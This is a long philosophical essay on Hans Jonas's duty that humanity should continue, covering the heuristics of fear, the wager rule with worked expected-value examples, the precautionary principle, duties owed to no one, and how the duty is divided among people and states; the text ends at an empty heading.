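Discourse ethicists agree with Jonas that humanity ought to continue, but they think his foundation for this claim is defective. Burckhart accuses him of conflating "is" and "ought", and thinks that any attempt to derive responsibility from a metaphysical idea of man begs the question. People's ability to take responsibility gives them a duty to do so only if the idea of man already included that duty. Being able to swim, for example, does not by itself give a man a duty to swim. He ought to swim out to someone who is drowning, but only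 because people ought to help those in danger.

Usami reports a similar criticism from Apel. Kant had argued that if a person ought to do something, he must be able to do it. Jonas reversed this, arguing that power over something vulnerable brings a duty to protect it. Apel thinks that power determines who has to act, but that a more basic principle is needed to explain why anyone must. For him, this is the principle that people accept by the act of arguing.

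Burckhart also finds Jonas's picture of responsibility too hierarchical. In it, parents look after children and politicians look after citizens, but Jonas says little about equals who share a responsibility. The criticism is fair for climate policy, since no country is the parent of the others. It has less force against the duty of existence, because people who do not exist yet cannot be anyone's partners in discussion. Still, Burckhart's *co-responsibility*, which people share and have to organise together, would help explain how the living should divide a duty that Jonas assigned to them collectively.

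Apel's main moral objection is that humanity's survival is not enough. As Usami explains it, Apel saw nothing in Jonas's principle to rule out dealing with overpopulation and scarce resources by letting people in the poorest countries starve. The survivors could be as free and responsible as before, so the imperative to preserve genuine human life would not by itself forbid the policy. Jonas would have condemned it, but he would have had to appeal to other duties, which he ranked below the duty of existence. Apel can reject it from the start, because the people who would starve are entitled to a say in the decision.

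Jonas had doubts about Apel's approach as well. According to Böhler, Apel offered him a grounding in the presuppositions of argument at a symposium in October 1985, and Jonas did not take it up. He suspected that philosophy of this kind made obligation depend on the human subject. He also doubted that a claim becomes legitimate just because nobody can sensibly deny it. This second doubt seems justified, because a person who says aloud that he is silent refutes himself, but it does not follow that he ought to be speaking.

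Böhler points out that Jonas used such arguments himself. Jonas argued against the theory that thoughts have no influence on what people do by saying that anyone who begins to think the matter over has already settled it. But he meant this argument to show that thinking has power, not that there ought always to be someone who thinks.

The late essay also shows why Jonas wanted an authority outside the human will. He distinguished what a person is responsible *for* from what he is responsible *to*. If a person is responsible to his own conscience, one can ask what gives conscience its authority, and the same question arises for every further answer. Jonas ended this regress with being as a whole. Tiarsmith replies that only something that needs no further justification can end it. If being can have that status, Jonas has not shown why morality cannot have it too.

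Followers of Jonas also object, as *Responsibility to Others in the Future* does, that Apel and Rawls both treat future people almost as if they were taking part in an exchange with us, although we can never meet them. In an imagined discussion with the people of 2300, we have to supply both sides, and may assume that they share our tastes. Jonas avoids this problem by asking first only that there be such people. But as Usami observes, he too has to rely on present knowledge and judgements when he decides which technologies people should give up.

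Usami does not decide between Jonas and Apel, and notes that both could support limits on carbon dioxide, deforestation and pesticides. They disagree about emergencies. A follower of Jonas can say that discussion may produce no agreement, or one that does not save humanity, and that humanity's survival has to come first when time is short. Usami takes Apel to hold that a humanity which survived by giving up human dignity might no longer be worth preserving.

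## How to decide when extinction is only a possibility

In Childlessness, people know that their choice will end humanity. Governments almost never face such a choice. They decide whether to license a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, or how much carbon dioxide industry may release, and the worst outcome is only a possibility. Someone can accept that there ought to be a humanity and still not know how large a chance of ending it is too large. Jonas offered a method for thinking about such dangers, and a rule for acting on them, in the second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

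### What fear is for

He called the method the *heuristics of fear*. A heuristic is an aid to finding something out. The method extends his point that people learn what belongs to the human essence by seeing it threatened. Dinneen quotes his reason: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." People who have clean water rarely think about it, but when the taps run brown they know at once that something is wrong, even though few could say exactly what makes water good. Jonas therefore advised moral philosophers to consult their fears before their wishes.

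Jonas used imaginary cases to discover principles, whereas lawyers use them to test principles they already have. For Jonas's purpose, a case only has to be possible. For example, a reader who imagines a population bred for obedience will probably recoil, and if he asks why, he may find that he values the ability to refuse. He would still have learned something about what he values if it turned out that nobody could breed people for obedience.

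Recoil can also mislead. Many people recoiled from vaccination and from the first birth after in vitro fertilisation in 1978, but most would have found on reflection that nothing they valued was under threat. Fear can help people notice a possible threat, but someone still has to check whether it is real. Jonas seems to have accepted this, since he treated fear as only the first word in the search for the good.

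Distant dangers frighten hardly anyone, which raises a different problem. In his 1972 lecture, Jonas thought that fear could restrain people only from consequences near enough to affect them. For remote consequences, he saw no substitute for awe of the sacred "with its unqualified veto", and he thought religion had lost the power to supply it. By 1979 he believed that people could learn to fear distant dangers. They had a duty to imagine the remote effects of their actions, and a further duty to let what they imagined move them. Dinneen contrasts this with the fear that Thomas Hobbes described, which overcomes a person who sees a violent death coming. Jonas thought that ordinary fear might be enough to prevent a nuclear war, but would do little against the slow damage from rising production, consumption and population, which would mostly fall on people not yet born.

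A duty to be afraid seems odd because nobody can feel fear at will. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, distinguishes several things that "you ought to be afraid" can mean: that the danger is real, that fear would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Ferguson thinks Jonas also demands that people deliberately imagine the fate of later generations, so that their feelings may change. People can choose to do this, just as they can choose to visit a hospital without choosing what they will feel there. Jonas needs a fear that leaves people able to think, since fear can fit the danger and still do harm. Ferguson gives the example of a scuba diver whose panic makes it harder for her to reach the surface safely.

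### Why the worse forecast comes first

Imaginary cases may be enough to discover principles, but a government also has to know what its policies will do, and forecasters disagree. Jonas's rule was to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand (2019) presents the rule as applying where forecasts vary. Suppose a government is considering cooling the earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. One competent team expects milder summers, another expects the monsoon to fail for decades, and nobody can tell which is right. Jonas would have the government act as if the second team were right.

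One of his reasons was the size of technology's steps. Evolution proceeds by small changes, most of which fail, and a failure usually harms only the organism that carries it. When a technological step affects everyone and cannot be reversed, even one serious mistake is too many. Technology also gathers momentum. People choose freely whether to take the first step, but then they build factories, train workers and form habits that make it much harder to stop. By the time there is strong evidence of harm, it may be too late to act on it.

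Jonas went further in the lecture and argued that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint". Since people could do more than they could foresee, he thought restraint was the next best thing to the wisdom they lacked.

If nobody has any idea what a technology will do, it may save humanity as easily as destroy it, so ignorance alone is no reason to use it or to hold back. Jonas's inference needs two further assumptions. The first is that people know present conditions allow humanity to survive, whereas a drastic change would be untested, and there are more ways to damage a working system than to improve it. The second is that waiting keeps the choice open. A government that delays releasing a self-spreading gene into wild mosquitoes can still release it in ten years, but it may be unable to recall the gene once released. Where both assumptions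 hold, ignorance is a good reason to wait. It is a much weaker reason if conditions are already getting worse, or if waiting does harm that nobody can undo, such as the deaths from malaria in those ten years.

When a government heeds a warning, often nothing terrible happens, and people then mock those who gave it. The Claremont Review of Books quotes Jonas as calling this "the height of injustice", because the point of predicting a disaster is to prevent it. In the 1970s, for example, chemists warned that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the layer did not collapse. But nothing terrible happens after a false alarm either. The chemists' warning is credible because others could measure the chlorine and ozone in the atmosphere and confirm that the process was under way. Without evidence of this kind, the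 absence of a disaster does not show that a warning was right.

### What a person may stake

Giving priority to the worse forecast still needs a justification, since nobody follows such a rule in ordinary life. A couple who followed it would never go on a picnic, because rain is always possible. Jonas justified the rule in the book's section "The Element of Wager in Human Action".

Anyone who acts without knowing the outcome is making a bet, and part of the stake usually belongs to other people. Jonas allowed people to risk some of the interests of others, provided they don't do so frivolously. He accepted that people's lives are too entangled for the strict rule that nobody may bet what isn't theirs, which would forbid even lighting a gas stove in a block of flats.

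Jonas held that no one may stake everything other people have, above all their lives, for personal advantage. A factory owner may risk annoying the town with noise, but may not risk poisoning it to increase his profits. Taken literally, this would again forbid the stove, since a gas explosion can kill the neighbours. He must therefore mean only serious risks to life, though he does not say how serious.

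A statesman may sometimes go further. If an enemy intends to enslave or exterminate a country's population, its government may decide to fight, even though defeat could mean the end of the country. Jonas thought a government could take this risk to avert the greatest evil, but not to gain the greatest good. People can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, and when they face ruin anyway, their leader can presume that they would agree to the risk. A government at peace could not presume this if it staked the nation on a war of conquest to make everyone rich, and it would have wronged its citizens even if it won.

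Jonas did not extend the statesman's permission to humanity as a whole. He thought that nobody could presume that future people would agree to their own non-existence, and that humanity has no right to end itself, whatever right an individual may have to end his own life. He concluded that no one may ever make "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" a stake "in the hazards of action".

The appeal to presumed agreement gives this conclusion little support. People who never exist have no agreement to override, just as they have no rights to violate. Living people can agree, but they might all agree to a gamble. The ban therefore depends on the duty of existence, and anyone who rejects that duty will see extinction as one very large loss among others.

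Jonas's ban is also broader than his argument for it. As he words it, the ban covers gambling with humanity's existence or essence for any purpose. But his contrast between war in self-defence and war for riches shows only what is wrong with gambling everything on an *improvement*, and the Claremont reviewer reads the ban as directed against people who want to improve the human lot whatever the consequences. The *wager rule* is this narrower ban, that nobody may stake humanity's existence or essence to make life better.

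### A gain of 100 and one chance in a thousand

Suppose a new technology will bring humanity a gain of 100 units with probability 0.999 and cause extinction with probability 0.001. Without the technology, life goes on as before, with no gain and no danger.

Economists usually compare such options by *expected value*. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. To do this, they need a number for extinction. If it counts as a loss of 10,000, the technology has an expected value of

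0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 99.9 − 10 = +89.9,

which is better than the zero for doing without it. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the result is

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 99.9 − 1,000 = −900.1,

and the technology is a bad bet. The verdict changes when the loss passes 99,900. The wager rule forbids the technology in both cases, because the gain is an improvement and the stake is humanity's existence. Nobody has to decide whether extinction is worth minus ten thousand or minus a million, which is an advantage, since it is hard to see how anyone could.

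Small risks of extinction add up when a society keeps taking them. A believer in expected value may reply that a chance of one in a thousand is small and that people accept worse odds for themselves when they take up mountaineering. But a society that accepts one such technology will probably be offered another. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is about 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving a thousand is about 37 per cent. If each generation accepts every bet that looks good by itself, humanity will sooner or later go extinct. People who want humanity to continue therefore have a reason to agree with Jonas even if they are unsure about his metaphysics.

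### When doing nothing is dangerous too

The example so far includes a perfectly safe option, which real governments seldom have. Suppose instead that the total chance of extinction is 0.002 without the technology, perhaps because of a disease that the technology would eliminate, and 0.001 with it, as before.

| | Expected value if extinction is a loss of 10,000 | Expected value if extinction is a loss of 1,000,000 | Under a flat ban on any risk of extinction |
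|---|---|---|---|
| Use the technology (0.001) | +89.9 | −900.1 | Forbidden |
| Do without it (0.002) | −20 | −2,000 | Forbidden |

On either estimate of the loss, the technology is now the better choice. A flat ban on risking humanity's existence forbids both options and so gives no guidance. Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help either, because both expected values become minus infinity and the calculation no longer distinguishes a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from a two-in-a-thousand chance.

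One solution is to apply the ban only to what people *do*. Jonas wrote of the hazards "of action", so on this reading a government that leaves the technology alone would be staking nothing, and the disease would be a misfortune. This keeps the rule consistent, but it doubles the danger and fits badly with a duty to see that there is a humanity. A government that let a comet strike to avoid the risks of a rocket launch would not have done its duty. It is also often unclear what counts as doing nothing, since a country that goes on burning coal is doing something every day.

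Another possible rule is to choose the option with the smallest chance of extinction. This gives the right answer in the table and suits the duty of existence. But if people followed it strictly, nothing else would matter unless two options carried exactly the same risk. A government would have to close every university if that lowered the risk by one in a billion. Jonas's concern for humanity's essence would rule out some of these sacrifices, since people who gave up all freedom for safety would lose what the imperative protects. But it would still allow a great deal of pointless poverty.

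A better solution uses Jonas's distinction between rescue and improvement. Nobody may risk humanity's existence to make life better, but people may take a risk to avert the greatest evil, as the statesman does when he fights an exterminating enemy. Jonas's sentence makes no such exception, but the exception follows his reason for allowing the statesman to fight. The wager rule then forbids the technology in the original example and permits it in the new one.

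The exception is easy to abuse, since the promoters of almost any dangerous project can describe it as a rescue. It is safer to judge the project by the figures than by their motives. The exception applies only if the project lowers the total chance of extinction and no safer way of lowering it is available. Suppose the technology had no effect on the disease and added its own 0.001 chance of extinction. The total would be 1 − 0.998 × 0.999, or just under 0.003. The government would be adding to a danger for the sake of a gain, and the wager rule would forbid it, however bad the disease was.

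Even this version leaves one kind of conflict unresolved, because Jonas protected humanity's essence as well as its existence. If people could prevent a permanent world tyranny only by risking a nuclear war, taking the risk would stake humanity's existence, and refusing it would stake its essence. Jaspers thought it could be permissible to take the risk. Jonas's principle forbids staking either and doesn't rank them.

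### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* in law is a milder rule of this kind. The version that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats.

Many writers credit Jonas with the precautionary principle. Dinneen says it is generally accepted that Jonas laid the principle's theoretical foundation, but he cites only Jonas's own book and adds that Jonas never speaks of the principle. Bertrand reports a similar claim by the scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson but questions it, and argues that two different kinds of precaution are involved.

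The dates count against the strong form of the claim. West Germany's 1974 clean-air law required operators of industrial plants to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment, five years before Jonas published his book. He may still have influenced what came later. Ferguson gathers evidence that speakers cited the book in settings ranging from ecological groups in remote villages to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Jonas recalled in his memoirs that members of all parties invoked him there, and that the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats were each determined not to let the other claim him as its own. Writers on Jonas also describe a notable influence on the German Greens, but Ferguson knows of no study in English that shows in detail how the Greens used his ideas.

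This is good evidence that politicians liked to quote Jonas, but not that he shaped any law or treaty. To show that, we would need drafts or debates in which somebody relied on his argument. On this evidence, Jonas gave a philosophical defence and a wider public to a principle that German lawyers already had.

His rule also differs from theirs in content. The Rio version covers many kinds of damage that would leave humanity in existence, and it lets governments consider what a measure costs. The wager rule covers far fewer dangers, but no gain can outweigh them. *A heurística do medo, muito além da precaução* ("The Heuristics of Fear, Far Beyond Precaution") argues that adopting the precautionary principle would not meet Jonas's concerns. The claim is plausible. A regulator who applied the principle to a drug that makes people docile might test it for years, find no harmful side effects and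 approve it, while Jonas would object to the docility itself.

### Paralysis

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. A strong version forbids any activity that may cause serious harm until somebody has shown that it is safe. But forbidding an activity may also cause serious harm. If regulators hold back a new medicine, they protect patients from unknown side effects, but other patients die for lack of it. The principle therefore forbids both the medicine and the delay. Similarly, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought that people overlook this problem because they notice only some dangers, usually the new and vivid ones.

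A flat ban on any risk of extinction fails in this way when inaction is dangerous too. The wager rule is less open to this objection because very few policies threaten humanity's existence. Holding back a medicine may lead to thousands of deaths, and governments have to weigh those deaths against the side effects, but neither choice threatens the species, so the rule leaves them free to decide. Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, so he and Jonas are closer on extinction than their general attitudes to fear suggest.

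The reply is weaker where Jonas speaks of humanity's essence. People have accused television, contraception and the pocket calculator of making human beings less human. If every such accusation counted, the rule would forbid nearly everything, including the proposed remedies. This is another reason to limit "essence" to the capacity for freedom and responsibility, and to apply the rule only when humanity as a whole might lose that capacity.

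Sunstein's point about vivid dangers also applies to Jonas's heuristics of fear. Jonas wanted people to learn to fear slow, undramatic harms, and to that extent he was correcting the same bias. But he mostly asked them to imagine what technology might do. Applying his method consistently would mean imagining the results of restraint just as vividly, such as famine after a ban on artificial fertiliser.

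### Which warnings count

The wager rule applies when humanity's existence is at stake, but one can imagine a way for almost anything to lead to extinction. For example, a new railway could bring two countries into conflict, and the conflict could become a nuclear war that nobody survives. Jonas did not clearly exclude such stories. He wrote that his principle reverses Descartes, who, in his search for certainty, treated whatever he could doubt as if it were false. Under Jonas's principle, when humanity's existence is at stake, people should treat what is doubtful but possible as if it were certain.

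Read literally, this would have stopped a good deal of physics. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started a new particle collider, some people feared that it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole earth into more of itself. A panel of physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the surface of the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This showed only that the disaster was extremely unlikely, not that it was impossible, but most people would think that was enough.

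If some risks of extinction are too small to count, the rule needs a threshold. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, faced this problem in 1942, when a colleague suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, a position as strict as Jonas's. Yet according to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, he had decided to stop the project if the chance turned out to be more than about three in a million.

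The wager rule with a threshold still differs from a calculation of expected value, which permits a greater risk of extinction when the possible gain is larger. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000, expected value permits a risk of up to about one in ten thousand for a gain of 100, and up to about one in a hundred for a gain of 10,000. A fixed threshold permits the same maximum risk whatever the gain. This preserves Jonas's main point that no improvement can justify gambling with humanity's existence.

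The limit has to apply to all such projects together. Otherwise a company could divide one unacceptable risk into a thousand acceptable ones. A thousand projects that each carry a three-in-a-million chance of extinction together carry a chance of about three in a thousand. Jonas's arguments don't yield a particular figure, so anyone who chooses one will have to defend it on other grounds.

A limit also works only if someone can estimate the risk. Specialists' estimates for a new technology may differ by a factor of hundreds, as they do for advanced AI. Jonas gives priority to the worse forecast, so a government following him would use the higher estimate, but without a further test a single pessimist could stop any project. At the least, a forecast should explain how the disaster could happen in a way that fits what scientists already know, and it should have withstood criticism from people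 with no stake in the project. It should also be better supported than the best argument that stopping the project would be just as dangerous. Jonas did not say who should make these judgements, but Apel's demand that a claim be tested against the objections of everyone it affects would help here.

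## What it means for a duty to be owed to no one

Jonas held that a generation that gambled with humanity's existence and lost would have broken a duty, even though nobody would be left for it to face. A company that gambles with a town's drinking water, by contrast, may later have to face the people it has poisoned. One might think Jonas was misusing the word "duty," because a duty is always owed to somebody.

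### The marks of a directed duty

A man promises Stephanie that he will help her move house on Saturday. Jonker (2020) uses a promise of this kind to introduce directed duties in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*. Like the neighbour who lent the ladder, Stephanie can insist on what she is owed or waive it. If she doesn't waive it and he breaks his promise, he wrongs her. He may then owe her an apology and compensation, such as the cost of the driver she had to hire.

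Suppose a man owes Stephanie his help. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) discusses three kinds of theory about what makes her the person he owes it to. On a control theory, usually called the will theory in debates about rights, he owes it to her because she can hold him to the duty or release him from it. On a demand theory, he owes it to her because she has the standing to demand it. On an interest theory, he owes it to her because her interests explain why he has the duty.

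May thinks that all three have serious difficulties, though none is hopeless. The will theory fits babies badly, since a baby can't release anyone from a duty, yet parents who starve a baby surely wrong it. The interest theory fits some promises badly. If the man promises Stephanie to drive her grandmother to hospital, the grandmother has more at stake, but he made the promise to Stephanie. A demand theorist has to explain what gives Stephanie her standing, and the obvious answer, that he owes her his help, is circular.

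The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known version of the interest theory, which he restated in "Right-Based Moralities", an essay in *Utility and Rights* (Frey 1984). On Raz's definition, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. Most interests don't meet this standard. Everyone in a town would benefit if it were beautiful, prosperous and tolerant, but one resident's interest in such a town isn't enough to impose a duty on anybody to make it so. Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, adds that Raz thought only a being of "ultimate value" can have rights. Jonas's idea of Man might have that sort of value, but it has no well-being, because nothing can make an idea better or worse off.

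The table compares the man's promise with two of the duties that Jonas discussed.

| | Helping Stephanie move | Feeding a newborn | Seeing that humanity continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand it? | Stephanie | Other people, on the baby's behalf | Any living person, but on nobody's behalf |
| Who can waive it? | Stephanie | No one | No one |
| Whom does a breach wrong? | Stephanie | The baby | No one |
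| Who should receive an apology or compensation? | Stephanie | The baby, if it survives | No one |

The last column needs some defence, because a duty may be owed to someone even if she has no right to its performance. De Kenessey (2019) argues that owing something to a person is not the same as her having a right to it. Raz, for example, thought that someone who harms a friend by accident and without fault has a duty to compensate her, which comes from the friendship and not from any right of hers. It would still be natural to say that he owes her compensation. Jonas showed that people who never exist have no right to exist, but people might still owe the duty of existence to somebody who has no right to its performance.

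Any duties owed to the dead or the living are additional to the duty of existence, which is owed to no one. Tiarsmith notes that people speak as if they harm a dead woman when they ignore her will, and many of the dead founded universities or planted forests in the belief that others would come after them. Children now alive may grow old with nobody to care for them. The dead and these children may well have complaints, but the complaints depend on what they hoped for or need, and the duty of existence does not. Jonas would not have withdrawn his imperative if all the dead had been indifferent to the future, and in Childlessness the living all agree and nobody goes without care.

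### Raz and the Van Gogh

Raz thought that a person can have a duty owed to no one. He imagined owning a Van Gogh painting. Because it is his, he has a right to destroy it. He also has reasons not to destroy it, since he could sell it for a large sum and many people would enjoy seeing it. But none of those people has a right that he preserve it. He concluded that he still has a duty to preserve the painting, though he owes it to no one.

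This case resembles that of the old violin, but Raz also explained why the owner would do wrong. He wrote that burning the painting and denying the duty would be "to do violence to art". The owner would show that he was blind to one of the values that make life meaningful. Everyone has a duty to respect these values, even people bored by pictures. Respecting a value is partly a matter of how people act, and some actions express that respect so directly that they become duties.

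The pleasure that others would get from the painting still matters to this argument because it helps explain why respect for art requires the owner to preserve the painting rather than show respect in some other way. But Raz thought that this pleasure alone gives the owner only a reason to preserve it, and that respect for art makes that reason a duty.

Raz admitted that his examples were unlikely to convince anyone who did not "at least half wish to be persuaded". He wanted to make such duties seem less absurd, and the Van Gogh example does that. Most people who hear of the fire would think, even before identifying a victim, that the owner had done something wrong.

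Raz's painting example gives less support to what Jonas wanted the duty to require. Raz explained the value of art by what it adds to the lives of people who experience it, so he took human lives as given and didn't explain why there should be any. The owner's duty also covers only preserving an existing painting, not commissioning a new one. Destroying every habitable place on earth would be like burning the painting, but deciding against a third child is like deciding not to paint. Ending humanity through childlessness falls somewhere in between, because people would end something that exists by declining to renew it. Raz shows that someone can have a duty owed to no one, but Jonas still needs his own argument that people have such a duty to continue humanity.

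### Is it only a value?

A critic can accept that it would be better to keep the painting but deny that anyone has a *duty* to keep it. On this view, art is valuable, and humanity's future may be too. People who care about such things are admirable, but failing to care breaks no obligation.

Raz considered one version of the objection, in which the owner should preserve the painting out of respect for art, not out of duty. He replied that the critic wrongly assumes a person with a duty must act *because* it is his duty. A father may have a duty to visit his sick daughter but go because he loves her.

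*Responsibilities that Do Not Derive from Rights* (2008), an unsigned blog essay, offers a compromise. It reserves the word "duty" for what somebody can demand and says the owner has a "responsibility" instead. He isn't free to ignore it, and others may criticise him if he burns the painting, but nobody can demand that he stop. This is mostly a change of name, since a requirement that the owner may not ignore, and that others may criticise him for ignoring, is what Raz meant by a duty. Somebody probably can demand that he stop, too. A dinner guest who sees the owner strike a match can tell him to put it out without claiming that the painting is hers or that she hoped to see it again.

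The critic is right that a duty must be more than a reason, even a strong one. Raz illustrated this with two neighbours. If one has locked himself out, a person ought to let him use the phone but has no duty to. If the person has promised the other to saw off an overhanging branch this week, he has a duty to do so. Yet he probably has more reason to lend the phone than to saw off the branch this week rather than next. So a duty differs in kind from other reasons, and the critic can fairly ask what the difference is when nobody has a claim.

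The philosopher Rowan Cruft distinguishes duties from ordinary reasons by how other people should react. He thinks someone who sets himself against a duty deserves a distinctive loss of respect, which he wouldn't deserve for going against an ordinary reason. Mill similarly thought, in *Utilitarianism*, that people call an act wrong only if they believe the agent ought to suffer for it in some way, through the law, the opinion of others or his own conscience. Neither account requires the people who react to be victims.

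A practical test of a duty is whether a person who fails to do it needs an excuse. Someone who never learns Greek doesn't need one, even though knowing Greek is a fine thing. The owner who burns a Van Gogh does, and it might be an acceptable excuse that he took the painting for a cheap copy, or that he had nothing else to burn when a child was freezing. People would discuss whether he could have known what it was, or whether there was other fuel in the house. This is how people hold one another accountable for duties, and it makes sense here even though he owes nobody compensation.

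The same test applies to the end of humanity. If a disease made everyone infertile, the last generation would have an excuse. If its members could have children but chose not to because they preferred quiet, someone who shares Jonas's view would say they had no excuse. Nobody would be left to blame them after they died, but that wouldn't make their choice any less wrong. A man who burns a painting and dies in the fire still acted wrongly when he set it alight. While they were alive, the members of the last generation could also question one another, and any of them could feel guilty.

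Someone like Narveson, who sees no moral reason for humanity to continue, will reply that the last generation needs no excuse. The test can't prove him wrong, but it shows that he disagrees with Jonas about what people must do, and that Jonas isn't confused about what a duty is.

### What is strict and what is open

On one natural reading, the imperative is partly a perfect duty and partly an imperfect one. The perfect part is that people must never destroy the conditions for human life. They must also do something to keep humanity going, but they may choose what and how much. The Van Gogh example suggests the same division, since its owner may never burn it but has some latitude about how often to have it cleaned.

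The reading works well for a scientist who could release a lethal virus, since ten years of refraining would not entitle her to stop for a day. It works less well for Childlessness, where people leave the earth intact and fail only in the positive part. If that part let them choose when to act, they could truthfully say each year that there was still time, until it was too late to have children.

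Their latitude must therefore have a limit. A debtor who may repay a loan at any time before Christmas can put it off in November but must pay by Christmas Eve. A population may likewise put off having children, or have very few, as long as enough people remain who are able and willing to have them later. Once any further delay would make its end unavoidable, the population must have successors, though it can still decide who will have them and how many there will be.

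The prohibition also leaves people some choice. A rule against every flight and every coal fire would be absurd. People have to keep total emissions below a dangerous level, but they can divide that total in many ways. The strict part of the duty is therefore better identified with the outcome, that genuine human life remains possible and does in fact continue, than with the prohibition. The open part covers both the prohibition and the positive effort, since people have a good deal of choice about how to divide the restraint and the work that this outcome requires.

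### Who bears the duty

To illustrate the problem of dividing the duty, Tiarsmith imagines five people in a sealed biosphere. Four use resources at a rate the biosphere could support if everyone did the same, and the fifth uses more. Suppose the biosphere can supply 10 units a year, the four use 2 each, and the fifth uses 4, for a total of 12. Tiarsmith concludes that all five are failing in their duty, because no one can meet it unless everyone does.

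This seems unfair to the four. The group is failing, but that doesn't mean each member has failed to do their share. Still, the four can't just point to their own good conduct while the air runs out. They could cut their use to 1.5 units each, which would bring the total back to 10, or they could make the fifth person stop. Doing one's share comes first, but when others don't do theirs, a person may have to do more or try to change what the others do.

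Humanity can't decide anything, since it has no government, so the duty has to fall on some smaller agent. States are the obvious candidates, because they can license laboratories, tax fuels and sign treaties. Tiarsmith gives a larger share of the duty to states that use more technology or have more influence over others, which fits Jonas's view that responsibility grows with power. A state can have influence without wealth or a strong army. For example, a poor country may be the main exporter of a material that some dangerous industry needs, and it can refuse to sell.

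An individual usually has too little power to endanger or save humanity, but can vote, refuse to work on a reckless project or report one. *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* (Chacón Aguirre, 2023) describes a form of responsibility that suits such people. Someone who takes a legal transatlantic flight isn't liable for the warming that results, and may not even deserve blame, but can still be asked what she is doing to change the arrangements that make such flights normal. Chacón Aguirre also reports the writer Naomi Klein's warning that talk of everyone being "in this together" may hide the part played by the 90 corporations that have done most to warm the earth. The warning applies to any collective duty, because if everyone bears the duty equally, those who could do most have an excuse for doing little.

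### A population that freely stops having children

In most emergencies, the duty of existence and the rights of living people require the same actions, since whatever would end humanity would also kill those people. The two can conflict over childlessness, because people have a right to decide whether to have children, and humanity ends if everyone decides not to.

The owner in Raz's example has a right to burn his painting and a duty not to. The right means others may not take the painting from him by force, and the duty means he does wrong if he burns it. In the same way, each member of the last generation may have a right to remain childless, though together they do wrong if none of them has children. People who accept Jonas's imperative could argue with them, pay for childcare or offer to bring up the children.

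Force would rarely be needed even if it were allowed. If only one person in a million refused to join an agreement to stop having children, a population of eight billion would include eight thousand people who could probably carry on without the rest. If the agreement were unanimous, nobody would want to force anyone. The conflict arises in the unusual case where those who object can't have children themselves. Suppose a few hundred people over sixty change their minds and control the police, while all the younger adults still refuse to have children. May the older people force them to?

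A duty owed to no one can still be strong enough to override someone's right. A man who breaks a lunch appointment to carry a Van Gogh out of a burning house does the right thing, although he should apologise to the friend who waited. But a forced pregnancy is a far more serious violation than a missed lunch, because it takes over a woman's body for months and uses her as a means to an end she rejects.

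Jonas can't dismiss the case by saying that forced births would destroy the human essence. As Tiarsmith points out, inhumane conduct now doesn't guarantee that people will act inhumanely later. The children might grow up free and responsible, and abolish the regime that produced them.

A better answer, which also applied to Loewe's last couple, is that a strict duty doesn't by itself entitle anyone to enforce it. When the state makes parents feed a baby, it acts for the baby. If it fined the owner of the Van Gogh, it would be acting for nobody in particular, but a fine is a modest burden. Forcing a pregnancy for nobody's sake does someone a very grave wrong to secure a result that no one can claim. The younger adults may be acting wrongly, and the old are free to keep telling them so, but the old should not force them to have children. This means accepting that humanity could end even though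 somebody had the power to prevent it, which Jonas may not have accepted.

### Inhumane means

Late in life, Jonas asked whether people may be inhumane so that human beings can go on living on earth. Tiarsmith reports that Jonas did not really try to answer, though he seemed to suggest that people might have to choose oppression in a desperate situation.

Jonas (1979) had said something similar in *Hen imod en teknologifilosofi*, the Danish translation of his essay "Toward a Philosophy of Technology", in the year he published his main book on ethics. He writes that once a situation becomes hopeless, people must do whatever will save life, so that ethical conduct can return after the storm. He inferred that humanity must never get into a lifeboat situation. People in an overloaded boat may have to decide whom to throw out, and the time to prevent this is before the ship sails. One task of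 an ethics of technology is therefore to protect the conditions in which people can act ethically.

Tiarsmith answers Jonas's question with the rule that inhumane means are permissible only if there is no other way to ensure that humanity continues. He tests the rule on a case in which one country's use of technology endangers everyone. Other states could put diplomatic pressure on that country, impose sanctions or threaten military action. Slaughtering its whole population would also remove the danger, but the rule forbids this as long as any of the milder measures would work. The rule also forbids powerful countries to keep poor ones from industrialising if they could reduce the danger by consuming less themselves.

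The rule blocks many abuses, but it permits the old to force the young in the case above, where by assumption nothing else will work. Tiarsmith accepts such consequences because he thinks that every valid moral principle includes a duty to preserve the conditions for morality. Someone who finds that argument unconvincing has less reason to let the duty override every other. The rule is also hard to apply. As Tiarsmith admits, nobody can be certain that only oppression will save humanity, because a new invention might still help. A tyrant could exploit this uncertainty by citing Jonas's advice to give priority to the worse forecast and arguing that it is too risky to assume milder measures will be enough.

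### Jonas on tyranny

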